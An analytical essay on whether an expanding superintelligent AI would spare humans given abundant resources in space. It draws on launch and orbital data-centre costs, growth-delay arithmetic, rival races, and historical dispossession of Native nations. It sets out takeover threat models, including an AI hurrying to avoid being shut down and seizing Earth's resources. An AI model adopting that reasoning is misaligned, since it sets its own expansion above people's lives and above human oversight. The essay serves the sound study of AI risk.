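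The formula applies when a settler who takes the occupied plot gives up the free one, as in a young colony with more land than people to work it. A power with enough workers and machines to use every profitable site will farm both, so if it spares the occupied plot it gives up the whole return of 9. Growth tends to push a power towards this position. As its settlers fill the free land at 12 miles and then at 60, the value of the same occupied plot rises from 4 to 100 and finally to 180, even if nobody's opinion of the incumbents changes.

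The mining company Rio Tinto made a choice of this kind in May 2020, when it blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, where Aboriginal people had left traces going back 46,000 years. The company told a parliamentary inquiry that three of its four designs for the mine would have avoided the shelters, and that the fourth gave it another 8 million tonnes of iron ore. It was shipping about that much from the region every nine days. Rio Tinto had plenty of other ore, but this ore lay next to a pit it was already digging, and it could take it without giving up the rest. It also misjudged *R*, since the outcry among investors forced out the chief executive.

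### The price of leaving Earth

For an AI, the town in the middle of the plain is wherever its chips, factories and power stations are, which at first means Earth. Orbit, the Moon and the asteroids are the free land, and launch is the main transport cost.

The cost of sending a kilogram to orbit has fallen from roughly $55,000 in the Space Shuttle era to a few thousand dollars today, according to Brown's *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000* (2026), though prices quoted for different rockets don't all measure the same thing. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, puts the historical average at $18,500 per kilogram. The company wants Starship, its new fully reusable rocket, to cut that by at least 99%, to about $185. Its public target is $100, which Starship has yet to reach, according to Space Insider's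 *Orbital AI Infrastructure*.

Several companies want to use cheaper launches to put AI data centres in orbit, so engineers have published detailed comparisons of the same activity on Earth and in space. Google's Suncatcher plan is among the more hopeful. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, calculate that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total mass it has launched. At that rate, the price would reach $200 by about 2035, but only if Starship flew about 180 times a year.

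They then calculate the annual cost of launching one kilowatt of solar power, spread over the life of the satellite. For a recent SpaceX Starlink design, this is $14,700 at today's launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, and it would fall to $810 at $200 per kilogram. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity, so launch could eventually cost about as much as power does now. The comparison leaves out the cost of chips, which both kinds of data centre need, and, more seriously, the cost of building the satellites.

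Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, is more hopeful still. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) quotes his October 2025 estimate that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years, with no continuing maintenance. Musk assumes that a tonne of satellite can supply 100 kilowatts. At that ratio, a gigawatt of computing would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, compared with $35–60 billion to build a gigawatt data centre on Earth.

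In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the physicist Slava Turyshev estimates that a satellite needs 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, including solar panels, radiators, batteries and other components, compared with Musk's figure of 10. Infrastructure on Earth costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, so a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt can compete only if building and launching it costs no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. The launch price of SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit.

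Orbital data centers would also need regular deliveries after the first launch. In a later paper, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev estimates that every megawatt in orbit would need about 400 repairs and replacements a year, most of them planned upgrades, and 5.3 to 9 tonnes of supplies. Even if Starship reached its target price of $100 per kilogram, launching his middle figure of 6.6 tonnes would cost $660,000 a year. That is about as much as the electricity bill the satellites were meant to avoid, which is about $600,000 a year for a megawatt on Earth, on van Berkel's figures.

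The most complete comparison so far of computing costs in orbit and on Earth is in another of Turyshev's papers, described in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026). With launch at $100 per kilogram, computing in orbit would still cost 19–29% more than on Earth. The two would cost the same only if electricity on Earth rose to about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what data centres pay in Texas.

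A company with a gigawatt data centre in Texas could pay about 17 cents more per kilowatt-hour before orbit became the better choice, which gives a location rent of about $1.5 billion a year. Capitalised at 5%, like the farm plot, that rent would be worth $30 billion, assuming orbit never gets cheaper.

By these estimates, the abundance of sunlight in space also matters little at this stage. Panels generate far more energy in orbit than on the ground, but five years of electricity for van Berkel's gigawatt data centre costs about $3 billion, well under a tenth of what its owner spends on building and running it. SpaceX's lawyers seem less confident than Musk. Reuters reported in April that the company's draft prospectus warned investors that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability".

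All these figures are for human companies using rockets and satellites that engineers can already design. A superintelligence might do far better, and physics would allow it to. Lifting a kilogram into low orbit takes at least 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, so a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would need about two weeks to generate the minimum energy required to lift it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that Starship's fuel costs about $8 per kilogram of payload. If that were the full cost of launch, it would add $320 per kilowatt, less than 1% of the project's cost.

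### What Earth has at the start

An AI that began on Earth would find four things there that it could not yet get in space.

Every chip, panel and rocket is now made on Earth, so computing in orbit depends on launches. By March 2026, SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total, and it has launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit worldwide each year since 2023. By Turyshev's weights, a single gigawatt of computing would be 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes. For some years, launch capacity will limit how much of the free room in orbit anyone can use, whatever the price of a launch.

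**Energy systems.** Power stations and grids already deliver electricity to factories. But unused alternatives are sometimes nearby too. Solar panels covering the Sahara, where few people live, could supply about 18 times the energy humanity uses today. An AI that needed only sunlight could use this land, and would gain very little by taking farms from people. But after just over four doublings of humanity's energy use, the desert could no longer meet demand, and the next best site might be in orbit.

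Over millions of years, hot water moving through rock has concentrated copper in Earth's ores to roughly a hundred times its average level in the crust. The Moon has had no such process. Asteroids contain vast amounts of iron and nickel, but the largest asteroid sample returned to Earth, 122 grams from Bennu, came from a mission that cost about $1.2 billion, while iron ore on Earth sells for around $100 a tonne.

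**Coolant.** Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. On Earth, air and water carry it off, but a satellite can only radiate it away, and Turyshev's design needs 2,500 square metres of radiator for each megawatt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI might boil off the oceans to cool its machines. Boiling them would absorb about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, as much heat as an industry a thousand times the size of humanity's would produce in some 6,000 years. The Sun emits that much energy in about ten seconds, so the oceans would be very valuable to a young industry but almost worthless to a finished Dyson swarm.

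Cheap launch would remove only some of these advantages. It would make orbit a good place to run computers, so an AI would have less reason to cover inhabited land with data centres. But as long as factories on Earth made the satellites, more launches would mean more mines, factories and power stations on the ground. Railways had a similar double effect in nineteenth-century America. They brought so much cheap grain from the West that many New England farmers gave up, but they also made land in Chicago, where the lines met, far more expensive.

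Earth keeps its advantage until there are mines and factories in space that can build more of themselves. Tomaswick is sceptical about orbital data centres for the next generation or two, but accepts that they would obviously be the better option once industry off Earth made launches unnecessary. Earth might then become the less convenient place to get resources. If most of an AI's factories were near Mercury, where sunlight is almost seven times as strong as at Earth, it would have to lift anything it took from Earth out of the planet's gravity and move it some 90 million kilometres. An AI with limited needs would then have little reason to take Earth, although one that could use everything still would.

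This is a better argument for toleration than the size of the solar system, but it applies only to people who are still alive by then. While the AI is small, the resources it can reach are Earth's, and using them sooner lets it grow sooner. How much growth it would lose by waiting depends on how fast its industry can compound.

### Where companies put data centres now

Companies that build data centres already pay heavily for the right location. Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's largest cluster of them, and developers there have paid more than $2 million an acre, while the average acre of American farmland sells for a little over $4,000. Developers pay this premium to be near fibre-optic cables, substations and many customers, so cheap land in Nebraska doesn't bring Loudoun's prices down.

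Grid connections are increasingly the scarce resource. Turyshev explains in *Orbital Data Centers* that new data centres in America are often limited less by total energy supply than by how quickly a utility can deliver power to a particular place. This is the best argument for putting data centres in orbit, where they wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection. But SpaceX, which has the cheapest rockets and says that only the Sun can meet AI's demand for energy, is building on Earth first. It spent $12.7 billion on capital investment in its AI business in 2025, and it doesn't expect to launch its first computing satellites before 2028.

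The processors that train a large AI model also need to be close to one another. Training takes hundreds of thousands of them, constantly exchanging data, and on Earth dense cabling connects them. In the constellations that van Berkel considers, each satellite would have laser links to only four or six others. He concludes that orbital data centres may be suitable for running finished models but are unlikely to compete with those on Earth for training the largest ones.

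The people who live near the best sites have often objected. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) found that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were worried about their utility bills, water and air.

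The residents won because they had votes, and because a company that built in defiance of the law would lose far more in court than the site was worth to it. In the inequality, the law makes *R* large. America's some two billion acres of other land don't explain the win, since that land was also there when companies chose those sites. Other land helps a little, because a company that can build in the next county has less reason to spend a fortune fighting the result. If every town near a good grid connection refused, the remaining sites would become more valuable and the fights over them would probably be harder.

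Supporters say orbital data centres would spare towns this trouble. The US Federal Communications Commission has cleared SpaceX to launch a million data-centre satellites, according to CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (2026). But Tomaswick reports that a data centre on the ground would be cheaper than one in orbit even at California's industrial electricity price of about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour. For now, a company that loses a vote in one town will usually do better to try another town than to build in orbit.

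## What delay costs during early growth

A developer that loses a local vote on a data centre loses a few months while it finds another site. If it were building a factory that builds more factories, it would also lose everything those factories could have made in the meantime. An AI's industry would grow in this way, so the first few years would be unusually valuable to the AI.

A stock of machines that grows at a steady rate *g* multiplies by e^(*gT*) over a time *T*, so it doubles every ln 2/*g*. If it doubles every year, one robot today becomes 1,024 in ten years, while a robot that starts work five years from now becomes only 32 by the same date. A power at this stage should therefore be willing to give up a good deal of later wealth for a mine or a power station now. The mines and power stations within its reach are on Earth, and people are using them.

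### From a share to a delay

Say that incumbents keep a share *s* of the stock the power could have started with. The power begins with 1 − *s* instead of 1, and it gets to where it would have started after a time *t*, where

(1 − *s*)e^(*gt*) = 1.

Solving for *t* gives ln(1/(1 − *s*))/*g*, which is the same as

log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) doubling times.

From then on, the power grows as it would have without the delay, but always later by the same amount of time.

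| Share left to incumbents | Delay in doubling times | Delay if the stock doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0145 | About 5 days |
| 10% | 0.15 | About 8 weeks |
| 50% | 1 | 1 year |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 years |

"Share" here means the share of whatever resource limits growth, which need not be land. If chips are the bottleneck, half the world's pasture might be close to 0% of the useful resources, and a few chip factories might be most of them.

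The formula also covers a fixed ration, where the power gives people the same amount every year. If that ration is at first a share *s* of what the power could have reinvested, the delay is the same as in the table. The ration soon becomes trivial compared with the power's output.

### What a late start does to the final total

Arriving a year late matters to a patient power only if it loses something by waiting. A power that wants as much of the universe as it can get loses galaxies, because the expansion of space is accelerating and distant galaxies keep moving beyond the reach of even light sent from here.

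In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that we lose about three a year. The reachable region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, and this proportion is nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting 100 million years about 2%. Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really". His figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

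The *cost of delay* is the share of final resources a power loses by reaching each stage of growth later. Multiplying the delays in the table by Ord's figure gives about 3 parts in a trillion for leaving incumbents 1% of the starting stock, 1 part in 5 billion for leaving them half, and 7 parts in 10 billion for leaving them nine-tenths. Coincidentally, an AI that never left the solar system would lose about the same proportion, because the Sun has about 5 billion years of steady light left.

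In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. On Ord's figure, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies, which fits Greenblatt's "well less than one billionth". Greenblatt doesn't derive the one-month estimate. A delay of that length corresponds to leaving people about 6% of the starting stock if the stock doubles every year, or half if it doubles every month. Faster growth therefore reduces what a power without rivals loses by sparing people, because it needs less time to replace the resources it leaves them.

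Leaving local resources to incumbents can therefore set an expanding power back greatly during early growth while barely reducing its final total. A power that left them half its starting stock would have half the resources it could have had for as long as it kept growing. Once it had taken everything within reach, it would have one part in 5 billion less. The argument from abundance is right that the final loss is tiny, and people who warn that an AI will want Earth first are right that the early loss is large.

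A loss of one part in 60 billion is still about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars. An AI whose concern for people did not grow with its wealth would have to value each living person at about three stars to accept that loss.

### Impatience

A power that prefers to have things sooner loses value from delay even if no galaxies move out of reach. If it discounts the future at 3% a year, an ordinary rate for a human investor, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it will ever have by 0.25%. That is 150 million times the loss from receding galaxies.

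Even slight impatience could lead an AI not to spare people. Greenblatt thinks a very small motive to spare them could fail if a month's delay reduced what the AI stood to gain by much more than one part in a million. That rate is about 0.0012% a year. At that discount rate, something 58,000 years away is worth half as much as the same thing today, so an AI could plan carefully for the next ten thousand years and still be too impatient by this standard.

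Fear of being stopped also gives an AI reason to grow quickly. Ord points out that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved a civilisation's chance of success by just one part in 5 billion. The same arithmetic favours haste when waiting is dangerous. If a month of slower growth gave humans or a rival a one-in-a-million chance of shutting the AI down, its expected loss from that risk would be about 60,000 times its loss from galaxies that moved out of reach during the month.

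Greenblatt replies that most impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they would care less about a prize that lies mostly in the distant future and would be more willing to accept a deal that benefited them now. This is reassuring about an AI with short-sighted preferences, but much less so about a patient AI that hurries because it expects someone to stop it.

### Rivals

In a *race*, rivals divide a prize according to how fast each has grown. Take two powers with equal stocks and the same growth rate. If both use everything they have, each ends up with half the prize. If one of them leaves half its starting stock to incumbents, it begins with ½ against its rival's 1, and its final share is

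½ ÷ (½ + 1) = ⅓.

The power has given up a sixth of the total, compared with one part in 5 billion if it had been alone. Even a power that left incumbents only 1% would end up with 49.7% of the total instead of 50%, a loss of about one part in 400. A small motive would not be nearly enough to justify that loss. The loss no longer depends on the doubling time, so fast growth no longer helps the incumbents.

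Delay does more harm if larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that they might. Once AI can do all work, a country can turn output into more labour and labour into more output, so its growth rate rises as it grows. Under the essay's simple equation, the gap between two rivals that don't trade or copy each other widens very quickly. Suppose one starts 1% smaller than the other. When the larger has grown to 100 times its original size, the smaller has grown to only about 50 times its own. When the larger has reached 10,000 times, the smaller is still below 100.

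Trade and copying would weaken this effect. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, but it and its allies together have more than half. Countries that are behind can also copy what the leader had to invent. Forethought finds this objection fairly convincing, and thinks a leader would need a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. If copying is easy, a power that falls behind because it spared incumbents can catch up.

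An incumbent that delays might not be able to catch up once a rival has claimed resources in space. Forethought describes a hypothetical country that produces 90% of world output because of a temporary technical lead. Ordinarily, its rivals would catch up after technology reached its limits. But if the country takes 90% of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, it keeps that share permanently. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 90% of the resources in space.

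If rivals are competing for the resources in space, whoever grows fastest on Earth will get most of them. The more resources there are in space, the more a week of growth on Earth is worth. Abundance in space therefore gives an AI with rivals a stronger reason to use Earth's resources, contrary to the argument that it would lead an AI to leave Earth alone.

A deadline can make even a short delay decisive. Forethought considers a company that has the only advanced AI, a trillion dollars' worth of machines, and nine months before anyone else catches up. If its machines doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion worth, more than the physical capital in the rest of the world, which is about $400 trillion. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, though not absurd. If the company lost one month by sparing somebody, it would end with $256 trillion and fail to overtake the rest of the world.

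### Could rivals agree to spare people?

If both powers leave incumbents the same share, each still gets half of the prize, and the loss is again only a short delay. Two powers that cared even slightly about people would both prefer this to a race in which neither spares anyone. But each would be tempted to cheat, since a power that takes the incumbents' half while its rival holds back gets two-thirds of the prize instead of half. Greenblatt therefore worries about a race only if the AIs fail to coordinate and any one of them would have to give up a substantial fraction of its resources to spare people.

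To keep such an agreement, the rivals would have to detect cheating and punish it in time. Detecting it might be easy on Earth, where anyone with a satellite can tell whether farms have turned into factories. Punishing it is harder, because with a one-year doubling time, a cheater will have grown fourfold if the others take two years to respond.

Forethought describes a reason for the strong to respect the weak. Among 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Powers that feared being next could have the same reason to protect incumbents. However, Forethought expects that a shared ideology or a binding promise could remove that fear, and suggests that countries might use AI to make promises they could not later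 break. Two AIs that trusted each other completely, for example, would not need to set a precedent of respecting the weak.

### Growth on Earth

The best published estimate of how fast robots could build more robots comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that if machines did all the work, the economy could double its output about once a year using only 2017 methods. With construction time included, doubling would still take well under two years.

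Economies grow slowly today mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces things that have worn out. Building twice as many factories makes little sense without twice as many workers. Robots remove that limit cheaply. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks.

Growth would begin more slowly, because there are few robots today and few machine tools to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. Leaving people 1% of the stock during the first doubling would therefore delay the AI by three weeks rather than five days.

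Binder has calculated how fast an automated economy could grow, not how fast it will. The person who posted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum liked the analysis but thought it gave very little indication of how likely such growth was. Binder expects owners to reinvest most of their output mainly because they will have to keep up with one another. He is in effect predicting a race, and in a race, sparing incumbents puts an owner at a serious disadvantage.

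Keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take about four-fifths of output at the start. This would delay an AI with no rivals by 2.3 doubling times, or a little over two years at Binder's rate, and the AI would lose about half a billionth of the reachable galaxies. Keeping everyone on a tenth of today's output would delay it by about eight weeks.

People who demanded a constant share of a growing economy would delay growth far more. Binder calculates that if half of all output went to people, the economy would double every 20 months instead of every 12. Going from humanity's present energy use to the whole output of the Sun takes about 44 doublings, so the extra eight months per doubling would add up to 29 years. That delay would mean losing about 6 billionths of the galaxies, which is still tiny but more than ten times the loss from feeding and housing everybody as well as the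 world does now.

The time needed for a given number of doublings depends on the growth rate. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a paper on the limits of energy supply, warns that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year and so shorten millennia of expansion to decades. This seems too strong, because by the paper's own rule the time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a fivefold increase in the rate would cut the time only to a fifth. Energy use would match the Sun's output in roughly 1,000 years at 3% and 200 years at 15%. It would take decades only if doubling times were close to Binder's.

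### The heat limit

Humanity's energy use now releases about 20 terawatts of heat, or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, which has almost no effect on the climate. After six more doublings, it would release 2.5 watts per square metre, about two-thirds of the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. That would eventually warm the planet by something like 2°C. After ten doublings, the figure would be 40 watts, and most of the planet would be too hot for people and crops.

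Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem, since they use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But covering all of Earth's land with panels would supply enough energy for only about eight doublings of present use, and would leave people nowhere to live. An AI that keeps growing on Earth at Binder's pace would therefore make the planet uninhabitable within about a decade of reaching that pace, either by heating it or by covering its land with panels.

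To keep Earth liveable, the AI would have to move its growth into space after about six doublings. If it would otherwise have stayed for ten doublings, it would start its space industry with a sixteenth of the resources, which would delay it by up to four doubling times. If each doubling took a year, the AI would lose up to 8 parts in 10 billion of the reachable galaxies. This is just within Greenblatt's guess that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth. If the first factories in space took five years to double, the delay would be up to 20 years and the loss up to 4 billionths.

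Either figure would matter little to a patient AI. But in a race, an AI that moved its industry off Earth four doublings before an equal rival might start in space with a sixteenth of its rival's stock and end up with a seventeenth of the resources at stake.

### Building around the Sun

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is the usual reference for how quickly an advanced industry could enclose the Sun. In its plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors that focus sunlight on power plants. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the power is used to launch rock into space. Other machines take five years to turn the rock into mirrors and put them in orbit, where they supply power for launching more rock. By these figures, each square metre of collector launches enough material in five years to make about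 670 more. The machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years, removing most of it in the last four.

The finished mirrors would have the same area as a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. If their builders left no gap for Earth, people would notice very little for about three decades, and then daylight would disappear within a few years.

The blogger thequantummilkman points out a flaw in this timetable in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*: the power beamed to Mercury near the end would turn into heat there. If the planet received the Sun's full output, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it all away, but the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin. The launch equipment would start to melt after about two decades. Keeping the machines cool enough to work would add decades to millennia, depending on how much heat they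 could withstand.

This objection applies even more strongly to Earth, which would be a worse source of material than Mercury. Pulling Earth apart would take more than 120 times as much energy, and Earth has only seven times the surface area from which to shed the heat. At the same temperature, the job would take nearly 20 times as long.

Thinner mirrors look like a better solution. Mercury would supply enough iron for mirrors half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame. The asteroid belt could supply enough material for the film, even though it has less than 1% of Mercury's mass. An AI using this design could enclose the Sun without touching any of the planets, and the main risk to Earth would be losing sunlight.

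Leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth's daylight would give up one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light. While the swarm was still growing, this would delay it by only a few minutes, but once the swarm was complete, the loss would be permanent. An AI that meant to stay in the solar system would lose about 70,000 times as much from the gap as from a year's delay. An AI bound for other galaxies would care much less about the gap, since the Sun is one of at least 10²¹ stars it could reach.

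Such an AI might not need a complete swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a finished swarm could collect enough energy in six hours to launch probes at every galaxy they could reach at 80% of the speed of light. Leaving a gap for Earth would add about a third of a second. A swarm 1% of the size could collect that energy in 25 days, and Earth would lose at most 1% of its sunlight. These figures depend on self-copying machines that weigh 30 grams, which nobody knows how to build. With 500-tonne machines, the upper limit in the paper, the launches would take the whole swarm about 11,400 years, so the AI would have a much stronger reason to finish the swarm. Leaving the gap would still add only about two months.

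Rivals would also have less reason to fight over the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth than over land on Earth. A builder who closed the gap would gain one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light, whereas one who seized people's farms and power stations in the first years might gain several per cent of everything at stake. If people survived the early race, a fairly weak agreement might be enough to protect their daylight.

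### Shelters and copies

An AI could also let Earth become uninhabitable and keep people somewhere else. Growing their food would take the most energy. If indoor farms turned about 1% of their electricity into calories, each person would need around 10 kilowatts, and 8 billion people would need 80 terawatts, four times humanity's present energy use. Using microbes to grow the food would take far less.

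Digital copies of people would need almost no material. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the connections in one brain take 100 terabytes to store, and calculate that a gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom as the ones and zeros, could hold the population of Britain. By the same figures, everyone alive would fit in about 130 grams of diamond, or 7 kilograms of something as dense as DNA. Scanning the brains would be harder. Greenblatt guesses that uploads might take a trillionth of an AI's resources, which is what the AI would lose by delaying its expansion for just under two days.

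| Stage, with a one-year doubling time | Keeping Earth liveable | Sheltering 8 billion people | Keeping only copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of growth | Days to about two years, depending on what people keep | Impossible: takes four times all present energy | Nobody can make them yet |
| After six doublings | Up to four years, if growth has to move to space | About a month | About two days, on Greenblatt's guess |
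| After ten doublings | Too late | About two days | About two days or less |
| Complete swarm | One part in 70,000 of the Sun's light, if Earth is still liveable | Less than a trillionth of the Sun's light | Less still |

Greenblatt ranks preserving Earth as the most resource-intensive of the three options, and over the whole expansion that is probably right. At the beginning, though, keeping people alive this way takes the fewest resources, because fields grow food with sunlight that the AI can't yet use. An AI that planned to move people into shelters, or to keep only copies of them, would have to leave them where they were until it could build the shelters or scan their brains. Those are also the years when a rival could gain the most by refusing to wait.

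## North America: removal on a continent with land to spare

The United States grew far more slowly than a robot economy might, but its records are good enough to test whether spare land protects the people already on it. Between 1780 and 1870, its settler population rose from under 3 million to about 38 million, doubling roughly every 24 years. For most of that time, it had much more land than its citizens could farm. Native nations claimed all of what is now the contiguous United States, so settlers were always taking somebody's land. But with so much to choose from, they could have gone around the people who wanted to stay.

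### What Native nations have left

In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021), Farrell, Burow and colleagues compared the earliest recorded lands of each tribe in the contiguous United States with its lands today. They pieced together the older locations from treaties, court cases, government maps and the tribes' own archives.

| How they counted the land | Earliest records | Today | Fall |
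|---|---|---|---|
| Each area once, if any tribe was there | 7.0 million km² | 427,000 km² | 93.9% |
| Each area once for every tribe there | 54.9 million km² | About 600,000 km² | 98.9% |

Of the tribes in the older records, 42.1% have no land today that the federal government or a state recognises as theirs. The rest have on average 2.6% of their former area, and half of them have 0.4% or less.

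The 98.9% figure is a share of an area nearly seven times the size of the contiguous United States, because it counts the same land once for each tribe connected to it. Tribes shared hunting grounds, moved with the seasons and replaced one another over time, so each place had a connection to almost eight tribes on average. The 93.9% figure is the better measure of how much of the country changed hands.

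Both figures depend on an uneven comparison. For the past, Farrell and colleagues credited a tribe with a whole county if it had lived in any part of it, because old boundaries were fluid and a narrower line would have missed seasonal movement. For the present, they used much smaller census areas. The county method exaggerates what many tribes once held, although the records also leave out some tribes, which lowers the historical total. The present-day total is also too high, since it includes large statistical areas in Oklahoma where most of the land now belongs to other people. The federal government holds about 56 million acres (227,000 square kilometres) in trust for tribes, roughly 3% of the area in the older records. Better data might change these percentages by a few points, but the loss would still be nearly total.

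The land tribes have now gets 23% less rain than the land they had before and is 19% less likely to lie over oil or gas. But it is lower and less rugged, which is usually better for farming. These differences only partly support the common account that the government pushed tribes onto the worst land in the country.

### Why land near settlers went first

Three economic historians have examined when tribes lost their land and what led up to it, which a comparison of two dates can't show. For each county, using today's boundaries, they found the first year between 1790 and 1871 in which a Native nation ceded any land there. (Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871.) They then looked at how many settlers per square mile lived in the county and in its most densely settled neighbour at the start of each decade.

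They used a *hazard model*, which estimates how likely an event is in a given period if it has not happened yet. In this model, the chance of a first cession is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*)e^(*βx*),

where *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline chance at time *t*, *x* is some characteristic of the county, and *β* measures how much that characteristic matters. If *β* were 0.7, for example, each extra unit of *x* would double the chance. The model included the county's own settler density, its neighbour's density and its area.

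Counties next to settled ones were more likely to lose land in any given decade than counties with equally few settlers and emptier neighbours. This was true even when the neighbouring county had only two to six settlers per square mile, the second-lowest band in the study. At six per square mile, a family of five would have had more than 500 acres, over three times what Congress later gave homesteaders. So a lack of land in their own county does not explain why settlers moved into the next one.

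This is what we would expect from location rent. A farm just across the county line could use the same roads, mills and river landings as existing farms, so it was worth more than equally good soil 300 miles further west. The distant land therefore did little to protect the people living just across the line.

But the result has other possible explanations, including that settlers walked across the boundary. In 1820, the smallest plot the government sold was 80 acres for $100 in cash, or 100 days' pay for a Massachusetts farmhand, and surveyors could take years to get land ready for sale. Many families squatted instead, and the fights that followed pressured the government to buy the land they occupied. In 1841, Congress gave squatters a permanent right to buy their plots before anyone else.

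Another explanation is that officials planned this pattern. *A Rush and a Push and the Land Is Ours* (Frymer, 2014) shows that George Washington wanted compact settlements with a strong barrier on the frontier, and that Thomas Jefferson wanted the country to be "full on this side" of the Mississippi before it spread beyond. The army was small, and a dense line of farms was easier to defend than scattered ones. A government that bought land one strip at a time for this reason would produce the same pattern even if every acre were equally valuable.

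The model also leaves out soil and rivers. A fertile valley that crossed a county line would attract settlers on one side and treaty commissioners on the other, even though neither group drew the other there. Settlers also sometimes gathered at a boundary because they expected the land beyond it to open. The study is therefore better evidence of the order in which nations lost land than of why they lost it. Comparing places where the same government faced land of very different value helps show whether demand for land mattered.

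### Georgia

In 1802, the federal government promised Georgia that it would buy out the Native nations within the state's borders when it could do so peacefully. By 1830, Georgia had gained about 20 million acres this way, and the Cherokees had about 5 million left, according to the introduction to *Speeches on the Passage of the Bill* (1830), a collection of speeches against removal. Georgia then had about 517,000 people, including those it enslaved, and about 60 acres per person, not counting the Cherokee land.

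The Cherokees refused to sell any more land. Their land was good for crops, they were already farming it, and prospectors had recently found gold there. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in May 1830 to help the president exchange land in the East for land beyond the Mississippi. In 1835, a small group of Cherokees signed a removal treaty that their nation's government rejected. Three years later, soldiers forced most of the nation, about 16,000 people, to move to what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

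Senator Theodore Frelinghuysen tried to stop the removal bill by pointing out how much land the country already had. In *Speech of Mr. Frelinghuysen, of New Jersey* (1830), he told the Senate that Native nations had ceded more than 214 million acres, while the government was selling only about a million a year. At that rate, he said, the land would last two centuries, "and yet we crave more". The Senate voted down his amendment to protect tribes that chose to stay.

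Frelinghuysen's estimate that the land would last two centuries assumed that sales would stay at a million acres a year. Six years later, in 1836, sales reached about 20 million acres. At that rate, all 214 million acres would have been sold in less than 11 years. An expanding power's surplus can look inexhaustible at the current rate of use but run out within a lifetime if use speeds up.

Those acres were not Georgia's. The federal government owned them, and most lay in other states and territories. Georgia gave its public land to its citizens by lottery, and the Cherokee country was the last large tract within its borders that it could hope to give them. This is a fair defence of the strong form of the argument that abundance protects incumbents, in which a power leaves them alone if it has comparable land elsewhere. But it also makes the argument much less useful to incumbents, because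 the United States could have plenty of land while the Georgia politicians who wanted the Cherokees gone did not.

### Michigan

The best comparison is within Michigan, where the federal government dealt with three related peoples in the same years. The Potawatomi lived on fertile land in the southwest that settlers wanted for farms. The Odawa and Ojibwe mostly lived further north, where winters were longer and the soil poorer. According to Central Michigan University's *The Potawatomi Experience of Federal Removal Policy*, officials concentrated on removing the Potawatomi and made little effort to move the other two. As late as 1825, the secretary of war was suggesting Michigan's Upper Peninsula as a place to send tribes from further south.

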